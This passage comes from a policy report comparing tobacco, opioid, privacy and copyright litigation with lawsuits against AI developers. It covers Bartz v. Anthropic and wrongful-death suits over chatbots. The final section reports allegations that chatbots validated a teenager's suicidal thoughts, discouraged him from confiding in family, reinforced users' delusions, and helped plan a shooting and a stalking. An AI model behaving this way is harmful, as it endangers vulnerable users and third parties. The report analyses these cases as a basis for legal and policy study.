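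New companies would owe anything only because the states and the big manufacturers had agreed to protect the signatories' market share. If the signatories lose more than two percentage points of the market compared with 1997, their payments can fall by three times the excess. For example, a drop from 97% to 90% exceeds the limit by five points and would cut the payments by 15%. A state avoids the cut if it passes and enforces a law that makes companies outside the agreement set aside a similar sum per cigarette. Its share of the cut then falls on states that did not. About 40 more companies have since joined, according to the Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement*. The clauses about competitors in Meta's deal address the same worry about losing market share.

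The conduct terms mostly concern marketing. They ban billboards, branded merchandise, advertising aimed at under-18s, and payments to put cigarettes in films. They also ban cartoons, including Joe Camel, which R. J. Reynolds had stopped using to advertise Camel cigarettes a year before the agreement.

### How much less people smoked

Tobacco companies obeyed the settlement's marketing rules. Viscusi and Hersch report that spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million in 1998 to $10 million in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. But promotional allowances and price discounts, which the agreement did not restrict, rose from $3.4 billion to $10.6 billion. The companies therefore gave smokers back part of the price increase that was supposed to discourage smoking.

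The tobacco settlement's ban on paid product placement may have reduced smoking in films. In *Did limits on payments for tobacco placements in US movies*, Morgenstern, Stoolmiller and colleagues (2016) examined 2,134 hit films and found no trend in on-screen smoking before 1998. Smoking appeared in 79% of the films from 1999 but only 41% of those from 2011. The timing fits the ban, though public attitudes to smoking were changing too.

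Surveys cited by the R Street Institute (2025), a think tank, also show a sharp drop in teenage smoking, from a peak of 36.4% of high school students in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003. This drop alone is weak evidence of the settlement's effect, because Americans were already giving up cigarettes. According to *Trends in cigarette consumption across the United States, with projections to 2035*, consumption has fallen by an average of 3.3% a year since 1980. At that rate, it would fall by about 13% in four years even without a lawsuit.

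Sloan and Trogdon (2004), in *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption*, tried to isolate the settlements' effect by modelling individual decisions to smoke in a national sample from 1990 to 2002. They estimated that by 2002 the settlements had reduced smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and over 65, and by 5% among those in between. If 25 in 100 people would otherwise have smoked, a 13% reduction leaves about 22 smokers and a 5% reduction about 24. Most of the effect came from higher prices, though there was some evidence that other measures also influenced young people.

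The result for older people is less certain than the result for the young. *The Effects of Increases in Cigarette Prices on Cigarette Consumption Among Smokers* (2015) found that smokers over 50 barely responded to the price increases that followed the settlement. Both findings could be right, because that study measured how much smokers smoked, whereas Sloan and Trogdon measured whether people smoked. But it would be odd if higher prices led many older people to quit and almost none to cut down.

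The suits may also have made it easier to raise ordinary cigarette taxes. *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement* (Trogdon and Sloan 2006) notes that average state cigarette taxes rose by nearly 90% between 1998 and 2002. An earlier version, *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies*, used beer taxes as a comparison and attributed about 10 cents a pack in taxes to the litigation.

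Later research makes price look less important in the long run. *Cigarette smoking decline among US young adults from 2000 to 2019* (Messer, Pierce and colleagues, 2024) covers people aged 18 to 24 in the 24 most populous states. Smoking fell everywhere, from 25.8% overall in 2000 to about 6% by 2019. By then it was no higher in states with low prices and little prevention spending than in states with high prices and high spending. In the main model, neither a state's prices nor its spending predicted who smoked.

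But a comparison between states can easily miss a change that affected them all at once. Average prices in those 24 states rose by 43% between 1998 and 2001, and a model that adjusts for each year's national level of smoking removes most of that rise from the comparison. Messer and colleagues also found hints that price mattered more before 2010. Most plausibly, the settlement reduced smoking modestly in its first years, mainly by raising cigarette prices, and most of the later decline had other causes.

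Rabin (2008), in *Tobacco Control Strategies*, ranks litigation below public information, smoke-free laws and taxes. The political scientist Martha Derthick goes further and argues that ordinary policymaking between 1964 and 1994 was reasonably effective and more faithful to the constitution than litigation. Consumption was falling well before the states sued, which gives her claim about effectiveness some support, but teenage smoking fell only after 1997.

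### Who got the tobacco money

The agreement did not require the states to spend the payments on reducing smoking. Between 2000 and 2005 they put 3.5% of the money into tobacco control and 23% into budget gaps. Kentucky allocated half of its share to helping tobacco farmers. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* reports that in fiscal year 2026 the states are spending $728.6 million on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit, 22% of what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. That is 3.4% of their combined revenue from tobacco taxes and the settlements, or about a tenth of the $7 billion from the settlements alone.

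*Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* (Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues, 2014) found that larger payments went with weaker tobacco control. It compared all 50 states and Washington, D.C., in four years between 1999 and 2006. Each extra dollar per resident was associated with a fall of 0.316 on a tobacco control index that runs from about −2 to +4. The size is hard to believe, since ten dollars would move a state across about half the scale, but the finding still counts against the hope that the money would pay for prevention.

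The payments also gave states a financial interest in the companies' survival. Many states sold bonds backed by future payments. In 2003 Philip Morris lost a $10.2 billion class action in Illinois and needed to post a $12 billion appeal bond, which threatened its next payment to the states. Tobacco bonds fell 20% in value, and California cancelled a planned sale. A state that relied on yearly payments from an AI developer would have the same reason to hope that other plaintiffs' suits against the developer failed.

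Fees from the tobacco settlements gave private law firms a strong incentive to look for similar cases against other industries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Suit Lawyers to Get Record $8.1 Billion*, arbitrators awarded that sum to the firms representing Florida, Texas and Mississippi, about 23% of what the three states recovered. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Lawyers Awarded $625 Million in Fees by Tobacco Arbitration Panel* (2001) puts fees for 27 states at about $13 billion, or 5% of the first 25 years' payments to all fifty. New York's lawyers had risked $2.4 million of their own money, plus years of work, and received 260 times that amount. The industry paid their fee on top of the state's settlement, so it did not reduce New York's share.

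### The opioid cases

Purdue Pharma began selling the painkiller OxyContin in the mid-1990s. Engstrom and Rabin count at least 5,000 plaintiffs in 1,400 private opioid suits in a first wave from 2001 to 2013, which largely failed. Like smokers, addicted plaintiffs faced the argument that they were responsible for their own condition. From 2014, more than 2,700 states, counties, cities and tribes brought their own suits.

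In December 2017 a panel of judges sent the federal opioid cases, mostly brought by local governments, to Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland. He said early on that he wanted to do something about the overdose crisis itself, and he pressed the parties to settle. The first bellwether trial, for two Ohio counties, was about to open in October 2019 when four companies settled for $260 million. Polster had no authority over the suits that attorneys general had filed in state courts, so a company that wanted to end the litigation had to satisfy both the local governments and the attorneys general. The later national deals therefore paid more if more local governments joined.

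Most of the governments relied on public nuisance. They argued that manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies had flooded communities with pills and should pay to repair the damage. A county suing for nuisance did not have to show which pill had harmed which resident. Courts disagreed about whether public nuisance, first used against problems like blocked roads and foul smells, could cover opioid sales.

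| Suit | First result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma against Johnson & Johnson | Judge ordered the company to pay $465 million (2019) | State supreme court reversed (2021) |
| California local governments against manufacturers | Judge ruled for the companies (2021) | Several of the companies later joined national settlements |
| Two Ohio counties against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | Jury found the pharmacies liable (2021), and Polster ordered them to pay $650 million | Ohio's supreme court held that state law bars such claims (2024) |
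| Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia, against distributors | Judge ruled for the companies (2022) | Federal appeals court revived the case (2025) |
| San Francisco against Walgreens | Judge found the company liable (2022) | Walgreens settled for $230 million |

The companies settled anyway. The three largest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and Johnson & Johnson up to $5 billion. CVS, Walgreens, Walmart and Kroger together agreed to pay about $15 billion, and the manufacturers Teva and Allergan more than $6 billion. With Purdue's $7.4 billion, these deals total about $55 billion. Engstrom and Rabin cite a 2017 government estimate that the crisis was costing the country more than $500 billion a year, so the settlements would cover about six weeks of that cost.

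The opioid negotiators had learned from the tobacco settlement, so the deals with the distributors and Johnson & Johnson require governments to spend at least 85% of the money on addressing the opioid crisis. Judge Polster also set a 15% cap on the contingency fees that local governments owed their lawyers.

The distributors' conduct terms go well beyond marketing. For ten years they must use data to detect suspicious orders, refuse to ship them, and report them to the states. They must cut off pharmacies that show signs of diverting pills to illegal buyers, and their sales staff may not influence those decisions. An independent clearinghouse combines data from all three companies, because a pharmacy could otherwise split a suspicious order among them without any of them noticing. But in 2023 some pharmacists complained that undisclosed ordering limits under these terms kept them from filling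 legitimate prescriptions, including for drugs other than opioids.

Purdue could not pay what it owed and filed for bankruptcy in 2019, after its owners, members of the Sackler family, had taken billions of dollars out of the company. The owners offered up to $6 billion in return for protection from all opioid suits, including suits by people who rejected the deal. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that bankruptcy law does not allow such protection without the claimants' consent. Under a replacement plan, which a judge approved in November 2025, the Sacklers and Purdue pay up to $7.4 billion, and creditors who do not consent can still sue the family. Some supporters of the original deal had feared that the ruling would prevent a settlement. Purdue's business has passed to Knoa Pharma, a new company without the Sacklers (Knoa Pharma, 2026).

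### Whether the opioid suits came too late

American doctors wrote about 255 million opioid prescriptions in 2012, the peak year, and about 142 million in 2020. Most of the decline therefore came before the first national settlement took effect in 2022. Pressure from the lawsuits may have caused some of it, but new medical guidelines, state limits on prescribing and wider alarm about addiction were also pushing prescriptions down.

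Deaths rose even as prescriptions fell. Illicit fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids had become the leading cause of overdose deaths by 2016, before the cases reached Polster. In 2021 synthetic opioids contributed to about 70,000 deaths and prescription opioids to about 17,000, and some deaths involved both. A rule that stops a pharmacy from ordering too many pills does nothing about fentanyl, and a person already addicted may turn to street drugs when the pills run out. Engstrom and Rabin consider this substitution a central difference between opioids and cigarettes.

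The opioid settlement money could still help by paying for addiction treatment and for naloxone, which reverses overdoses. Overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, when the money had been arriving for about two years. But the illegal drug supply was also changing, and nobody has convincingly separated the two effects.

Lawyers were already suing on behalf of opioid patients in 2001, when most of the damage was still avoidable, but the patients lost. Lawsuits became powerful only when so many people had died that governments could present the deaths as a public cost.

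### How far the comparison with AI goes

When the states sued the tobacco companies, they had four decades of research on the harm and could use Medicaid spending to put a price on it. Suits over chatbots and suicide also involve harm that has already happened. But the tobacco and opioid suits worked by adding up the cost of existing illness and death, which cannot be done for a catastrophe that has not happened.

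Proving cause may be easier for individual AI plaintiffs than it was for smokers, because a transcript can show exactly what a chatbot told the person who died. It may be harder for a state suing over the whole population. Lung cancer was extremely rare before cigarettes became popular, while suicide and psychosis were common long before chatbots, so it takes much better data to show that chatbots increased them. Tobacco's history could therefore run in reverse, with individuals doing better in court than governments that sue for public costs. (A state suing for deception could avoid the problem, as the states suing Meta did.)

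Chatbots also change much faster than cigarettes. The 1998 ban on cartoons in cigarette advertising still makes sense, but a rule about one model's answers could be useless two models later. The opioid distributors' terms would transfer better because they govern how a company watches for misuse. A comparable AI settlement could require developers to detect users who seek help with weapons, close their accounts, and warn other developers through a shared clearinghouse. No AI settlement is known to contain such a term.

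The reach of a similar settlement with AI developers would depend on who signed. The four original tobacco signatories sold about 98% of cigarettes in the United States in 1997, and a few large developers likewise account for most chatbot conversations. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where no company can monitor the user. A lonely teenager will probably still use whatever app is popular, but someone planning an attack has a strong reason to switch to an open-weight model, much as people who lost access to opioid pills turned to heroin and fentanyl.

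The government also supervised opioids more closely than tobacco. Luff (2015) writes that before the 1990s tobacco faced little more than modest advertising restrictions. Opioids already needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and the Drug Enforcement Administration required distributors to report suspicious orders. The opioid suits partly enforced duties that companies had neglected and officials had failed to police. AI is closer to tobacco in this respect, which may be the most hopeful part of the comparison. Engstrom and Rabin argue that litigation works best as a catalyst, by exposing hidden information and making it politically easier to act against a powerful industry. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes in 2009, and Viscusi and Hersch trace that law to the failed attempts to settle the states' suits in Congress. But the law came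 eleven years after the settlement, which would be a long time to wait for an AI regulator.

The tobacco settlement did the most good through a charge on every pack of cigarettes, which would be the hardest part to copy for AI. Selling fewer packs reduces disease and deaths because each pack does roughly similar damage. With a model that could help someone build a weapon, one conversation in a billion might do nearly all the harm, so a charge on every conversation would mostly discourage harmless ones.

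## Fixed damages per violation in privacy and copyright class actions

Privacy and copyright laws that provide statutory damages set an amount owed for each violation, so plaintiff firms can sue even when the losses are tiny or can't be measured.

Suppose an app scans the faces of 2 million people without asking. If each of them could prove a loss of $1, the class could claim $2 million. A law firm with a 30% chance of winning and a fee of a quarter of the recovery could expect $150,000, far less than the case would cost. If a statute sets damages at $1,000 a person, the same conduct creates a $2 billion claim. With the same 30% chance of settling for a tenth of that after five years, the firm's expected fee would be $15 million, worth about $6 million today at a required return of 20%.

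A fixed sum also makes a class easier to certify. A judge cannot calculate damages for Ruth Keller's stroke and another user's breakdown together, but everyone whose face the app scanned can claim the same $1,000. Lawyers therefore have reason to look for harms with damages set by statute, whether or not these are the worst harms a company causes.

### Illinois's biometric law

The best-known American example is the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which Illinois passed in 2008. A company must tell people in writing, and get their written consent, before it collects their fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans. Someone whose rights the company violates can claim $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, plus lawyers' fees. Legislators passed the law as a precaution, because people can't replace stolen biometric data the way they can replace a stolen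 card number.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she did not have to show any injury beyond the violation itself. The ruling left companies that had used fingerprint time clocks for years without a consent form with a large and easily calculated liability.

Facebook faced the largest of these claims. Illinois users sued in 2015 over a feature that recognised faces in photographs and suggested whom to tag. The class had about 6.9 million members, so the statute implied damages of $6.9 billion for negligence or $34.5 billion for recklessness. Facebook first offered $550 million, then raised this to $650 million after the judge questioned the discount. That came to $94 per class member, less than a tenth of the statute's $1,000 minimum. But only about 1.6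 million people filed claims, so the judge expected each to receive at least $345.

The state supreme court made the sums much larger in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) by holding that a company breaks the law each time it scans someone, not only the first time. A worker who scanned a finger four times a shift for 250 shifts a year would have 5,000 claims after five years, worth at least $5 million. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. The court replied that judges could award less and invited the legislature to reconsider.

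The legislature did so in August 2024. Under the amendment, a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. The worker's $5 million claim falls to $1,000, or $5,000 if the employer was reckless. White Castle's workers could together have claimed between $9.5 million and $47.5 million. That would not have threatened to ruin the company, but a plaintiff firm would still have had most of its incentive to sue.

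### A settlement paid in shares

Clearview AI sells a facial recognition service, mostly to police forces, that it built from billions of photographs copied from the web. It could not have paid even a small fraction of the statutory damages it faced. A company in this position is judgment-proof, so a larger claim does not deter it any further.

In a settlement that a federal judge in Chicago approved in March 2025, the class lawyers instead accepted the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, then estimated at about $52 million. The class is paid if Clearview goes public or is sold, or it can choose a share of revenue instead. Class members will therefore receive more if Clearview sells more searches of their faces. More than twenty state attorneys general objected, partly because the settlement did not require Clearview to change its practices.

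BIPA also lets plaintiffs ask for a court order. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the same statute and obtained one in 2022. The order banned most sales to private companies nationwide and barred sales to Illinois police for five years. The two cases involved the same defendant and the same law, so their outcomes probably differed largely because the plaintiffs wanted different things.

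### Limits on claims without a loss

Federal courts have since made it harder to bring claims without a measurable loss. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals, and had sent false reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that only those 1,853 could collect damages, because a false label kept in the bureau's files had not concretely harmed the other 6,332.

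In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, some class members had misleading credit files that were never shared with third parties. The Supreme Court compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and cannot sue over the danger because she arrived safely. This reasoning makes it harder to sue an AI developer in federal court over a harm that was risked but never happened, since Congress cannot create a right to sue there simply by attaching a fixed sum to the risk. State courts do not have to follow the rule, and Illinois courts continue to hear claims under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act that a federal court might reject.

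A second difficulty is that some classes are too large for each member to receive a meaningful payment. In 2013 Google agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle a class action over passing on users' search terms. Divided among 129 million users, that would have been less than seven cents each, so most of the money was to go to six universities and nonprofits, and over $2 million to the lawyers. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent the case back over the question of concrete harm, without deciding whether such settlements are fair. People who think damages belong to the victims object to these settlements. Who receives the money matters less for deterrence, unless the company would have given it to the same charities anyway.

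### Recent cases against Google and Meta

A 2025 verdict against Google shows how much fixed damages matter. A San Francisco jury found that the company had collected data from 98 million people who had switched off a tracking setting. The plaintiffs' successful claims carried no statutory damages, so the jury had to estimate the harm. The plaintiffs asked for more than $31 billion, and the jury awarded $425.7 million, or about $4.34 a person. The judge later refused to order Google to give up another $2.36 billion in profits or to stop the disputed practice.

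California's wiretapping law, by contrast, provides $5,000 per violation. In August 2025 another San Francisco jury found that Meta had broken it by collecting information that women entered into Flo, a period-tracking app. A million violations would mean $5 billion in damages. Lawyers are now using this 1967 law against AI products. In one case, people who called companies such as Verizon allege that Google's customer-service AI listened in. A federal judge let the claim proceed in 2025 because Google was able to use the calls to improve its models, whether or not it had done so.

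The private lawsuit that most changed Google's conduct won no money for the class. Users of Chrome's Incognito mode had demanded at least $5 billion for secret tracking, but the judge refused to certify a class for damages and allowed one only for a court order. Since the lawyers could not win damages for the class, they had good reason to bargain for other terms. In the 2024 settlement, Google agreed to delete or anonymise billions of browsing records, rewrite its disclosures and block third-party cookies in Incognito by default for five years.

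### Bartz v. Anthropic

Copyright law offers the largest fixed sums. AI developers copy millions of works, and for each one copied unlawfully a court can award between $750 and $30,000, up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, or as little as $200 if it was innocent.

Anthropic began copying books soon after its founding in 2021. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a co-founder downloaded 196,640 pirated books early that year and at least five million more from the pirate library LibGen in June. The company downloaded another two million from a second pirate library, PiLiMi, in 2022. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog".

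Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. He compared the model to a reader who learns from books and then writes something different, and he stressed that the authors did not accuse Claude of reproducing their work for users. He also held that Anthropic could lawfully scan books it had bought. But the company had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies, even if it later used some of them for training. The authors could still go to trial over the piracy, although they had lost on the question that mattered most to the AI industry.

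In July Alsup certified a class of copyright owners whose books were in the two pirate libraries. He refused to certify one for the books Anthropic had bought and scanned, according to Mondaq's *Judge certifies authors copyright class action against Anthropic*. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration, which is generally a condition for statutory damages. The seven million pirated copies included many duplicates and unregistered books, and the final list had 482,460 works. An author whose publisher had failed to register her book in time got nothing from the settlement, though Anthropic had copied it in the same way.

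| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200 (minimum for innocent copying) | $96 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| $3,109 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful copying) | $72.4 billion |

Before the list was final, Anthropic told the appeals court that it could owe hundreds of billions of dollars and was under huge pressure to settle, according to Law360. Alsup's fair use ruling had put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $1 billion. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit that supports wide access to writing, agreed with Anthropic and warned that certification would be a "death knell", because a company facing ruin would settle and leave important questions about AI and copyright undecided. Chang (2026) likewise argues that statutory damages are an inequitable route to certifying classes against AI developers. Alsup had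 rejected the argument that the damages were too large for a class action, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025).

Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, about six weeks after the class was certified and before the appeals court had decided whether to hear its challenge. The statutory damages must have weighed heavily in that decision, but so did the facts. Alsup had already rejected the company's main defence on the pirated library, and its messages showed that it knew where the books came from.

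The authors also had reasons to avoid a trial, since they could have lost and a court might not have upheld a very large award. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) quotes a warning from the Facebook face-recognition case that a multi-billion-dollar statutory damages award could violate the defendant's right to due process. The $72.4 billion maximum was useful as a threat, but the authors had little chance of collecting it.

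### Who was paid

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Owners had filed claims for 440,490 works, 91% of the list. Writer Beware reproduces a calculation that leaves about $3,127 for each claimed work after fees and expenses. Authors with a publishing contract still in force usually split this equally with the publisher, so Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, expects about $21 million.

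The class lawyers asked for $300 million, then $187.5 million. The judge awarded $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund, by multiplying the $27.1 million value of their time by 3.75. That is far below the one-third share common in injury cases, but still works out at about $2,950 an hour. At that fee, and with $2.6 million in expenses, the case would have been worth bringing if it had at least a 29% chance of success, ignoring the delay in payment. At $187.5 million, a 16% chance would have been enough. A judge who cuts a fee after a win therefore discourages lawyers from taking the next untested case.

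Three appeals followed in August, two of them from law firms seeking a share of the fees. Payments have started despite these appeals. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first instalment, about 70% of each award, was expected to go out in the week of 23 November. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that authors began to receive it that week, at $2,203.56 per work. Anthropic originally had until September 2027 to finish paying, but *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026) says its stock market listing makes the final $450 million due within 30 days.

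The settlement has not ended the copyright litigation. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) describes it as the first settlement among dozens of suits against AI companies. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have sued Anthropic separately. Music publishers sued it in January 2026 over some 20,000 songs and asked for about $3 billion, or about $150,000 per song. The law on training is unsettled. Two days after Alsup's fair use ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing books.

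### Did the companies change?

The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Anthropic does not have to delete or retrain any model, so the settlement did not change Claude. Anthropic told the court that no part of either library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that the company trained some models on parts of both libraries, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement if it never released those models commercially.

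Some authors asked for more, including licensing schemes, credit for sources and the deletion of models. Martínez-Olguín replied that these requests went beyond the settlement. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, found that some authors consider the money small compared with the continuing threat from AI developers. Authors kept the right to sue over anything Claude writes and over Anthropic's conduct after 25 August 2025.

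Anthropic began changing how it obtained books six months before the authors sued, so this suit was not the cause. In February 2024 it hired a former Google executive to find a new source, and it then bought and scanned millions of printed books. By then staff were "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". Other authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta, so the general threat of copyright suits may well have contributed. If so, it seems to have deterred Anthropic before any plaintiff had won anything.

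The settlement should strengthen that deterrent. If a used copy costs $20, Anthropic could have bought every book on the list for less than $10 million, about a 150th of what it is paying. At those prices, a developer would do better to buy books than to pirate them. But this only encourages developers to buy one copy of each book. Under Alsup's ruling, they still owe authors nothing for training on that copy, which is what many authors most object to.

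The evidence from BIPA is also mixed. No systematic study seems to have compared companies' data practices before and after they were sued, so the best evidence comes from products that differ between states. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, in Illinois, and Amazon's Ring doorbells can identify familiar visitors in most of the country but not there. These companies clearly changed their conduct because of the law, since they offer the same features elsewhere. Private suits cannot be the only cause, however, because Ring also withholds the feature in Texas, where only the attorney general can enforce the biometric law.

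Facebook made the largest change. The settlement required it to turn face recognition off for users who had not opted in and to delete the face data of class members who did not consent. In November 2021, nine months after the judge approved those terms, the company announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear rules. It was also under a 2019 federal privacy order, so the suit was one of several pressures. Meta partly reversed the change in 2024, when it began testing face recognition to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts.

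BIPA plaintiffs sued many employers over fingerprint clocks, and those employers can sometimes comply just by having workers sign a form. A worker who needs the job will sign, and the employer will collect the same fingerprint as before. Getting the signature is a real change in conduct and satisfies the statute, but it may do little for privacy.

Fixed damages therefore seem to change conduct most reliably when obeying the law costs much less than breaking it. A company can comply cheaply by buying a book, printing a consent form or not offering a feature in one state. Thorough safety testing can delay a model that earns billions of dollars, so the penalty would have to be much larger to change a developer's conduct.

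### Why no one has priced a dangerous model

No American law appears to give private plaintiffs a fixed sum for the release of a model with a dangerous capability, or for an inadequate safety test. A firm deciding how to spend 34,000 hours, the total the class lawyers in *Bartz* expect to work, will therefore sue a developer for pirating books rather than for careless testing, even if it thinks the testing matters more.

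BIPA shows that a legislature can set damages for a risk before anyone suffers a loss. After *TransUnion*, such claims might have to go to state courts, but the harder problem is deciding what counts as one violation. Faces and books are easy to count, and copying a thousand books is roughly a thousand times as bad as copying one. An inadequate test, however, happens once, no matter how many people it endangers. A developer would hardly notice a single penalty of $150,000, the copyright maximum. If the law instead charged $1,000 for each user of a badly tested model, a harmless chatbot with 100 million users would cost its developer $100 billion, while a far more dangerous model that only 2,000 of the developer's own staff could use would cost it $2 million.

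## Injury suits against chatbot makers and the changes that followed

Families who sue over a chatbot usually cannot claim a fixed sum set by statute, so they must prove that the developer's wrongdoing injured or killed someone. None of these suits appears to have reached a jury yet, but Character.AI and OpenAI have both changed their chatbots several times since the first suit over a death was filed in October 2024. These cases are therefore the most direct test of whether AI developers change their conduct in response to lawsuits.

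### Suicides and delusions

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. Her lawyers came from the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law. She alleged that the app's humanlike design had drawn her son into a harmful dependence on it.

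In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She kept Google in it for two reasons, according to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026). Garcia had alleged that Google supplied essential technology and computing power, which could make it liable as a component maker. She had also alleged enough to suggest that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product and helped it anyway. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, and Google and Character.AI settled with families in three other states at about the same time. The terms are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they require any change to the chatbot.

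In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI through the law firm Edelson PC. They allege that GPT-4o, the model he used, made him dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The firm also alleges that OpenAI, to keep users engaged, had just dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. OpenAI denies causing his death.

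On 6 November 2025 the two organisations behind the Garcia case filed seven more suits against OpenAI, one of them with the Lanier Law Firm. Four concern suicides, and three concern people who survived delusions that they blame on ChatGPT. The lawyers then asked for a coordinated proceeding that would include the Raine case. According to their petition, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), all eight cases involve GPT-4o, and the lawyers expected to question at least 20 company witnesses and 15 experts, work that the cases could share.

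Judge Stephen Murphy approved the request on 3 February 2026, creating JCCP No. 5431 with twelve cases. OpenAI had supported coordination. The Raines had opposed it, probably because it would delay their case, which was the oldest. The order paused every case until a new judge took over, which protected OpenAI from an early trial, but coordination also made it cheaper for other families to sue.

More of them have. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. By 1 December the proceeding had 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). (Nine states have also sued OpenAI.)

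One new case closely resembles Ruth Keller's. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

### Shootings and other violence

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had deactivated her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after the company's systems flagged it, but had not told the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

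The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was badly injured, sued OpenAI in a British Columbia court in March. Edelson PC filed seven suits for victims in April and another thirty in September, all in federal court in San Francisco. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), their central allegation is that OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the Canadian police and its public relations executives overruled them. OpenAI says that public relations played no part in the decision.

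Vandana Joshi, who represents the estate of a man killed at Florida State University in April 2025, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and helped him plan the shooting, including by telling him when the campus would be busiest.

Edelson PC has brought several other cases over violence. One concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoia about her. In the case over the alleged Miami plot, the family of Jonathan Gavalas says that Google's Gemini sent him, armed with knives, to a site near the airport. A third plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT helped her former partner stalk her. She says that OpenAI's systems shut down his account over "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer then restored it.

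### The developers' defences

The families would benefit most from a ruling that a chatbot is a product, because they could then win by proving a defect, without proving that the developer was careless. In the Garcia case, Conway allowed product claims over the design of Character.AI's app but not over the ideas expressed in it. She based this distinction on earlier rulings. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and one had rejected a product claim that the video game *Mortal Kombat* inspired a stabbing, but another had treated the Lyft app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app itself. Tech Justice Law reads Conway's decision more broadly, as a ruling that the language model is a product.

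OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically seen software that way. Joshi replies that OpenAI itself calls ChatGPT a product. If courts accept OpenAI's argument, the coordinated cases will be harder to win. But Dreyer's prediction that they would all fail seems too strong, since all eight cases in the petition also include negligence claims.

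Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment. It compared Garcia's suit to dismissed suits that had blamed suicides on music, films or games. Conway was not persuaded at that early stage, writing in a passage quoted by Futurism that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but Conway refused to allow one, and the settlement then ended the case.

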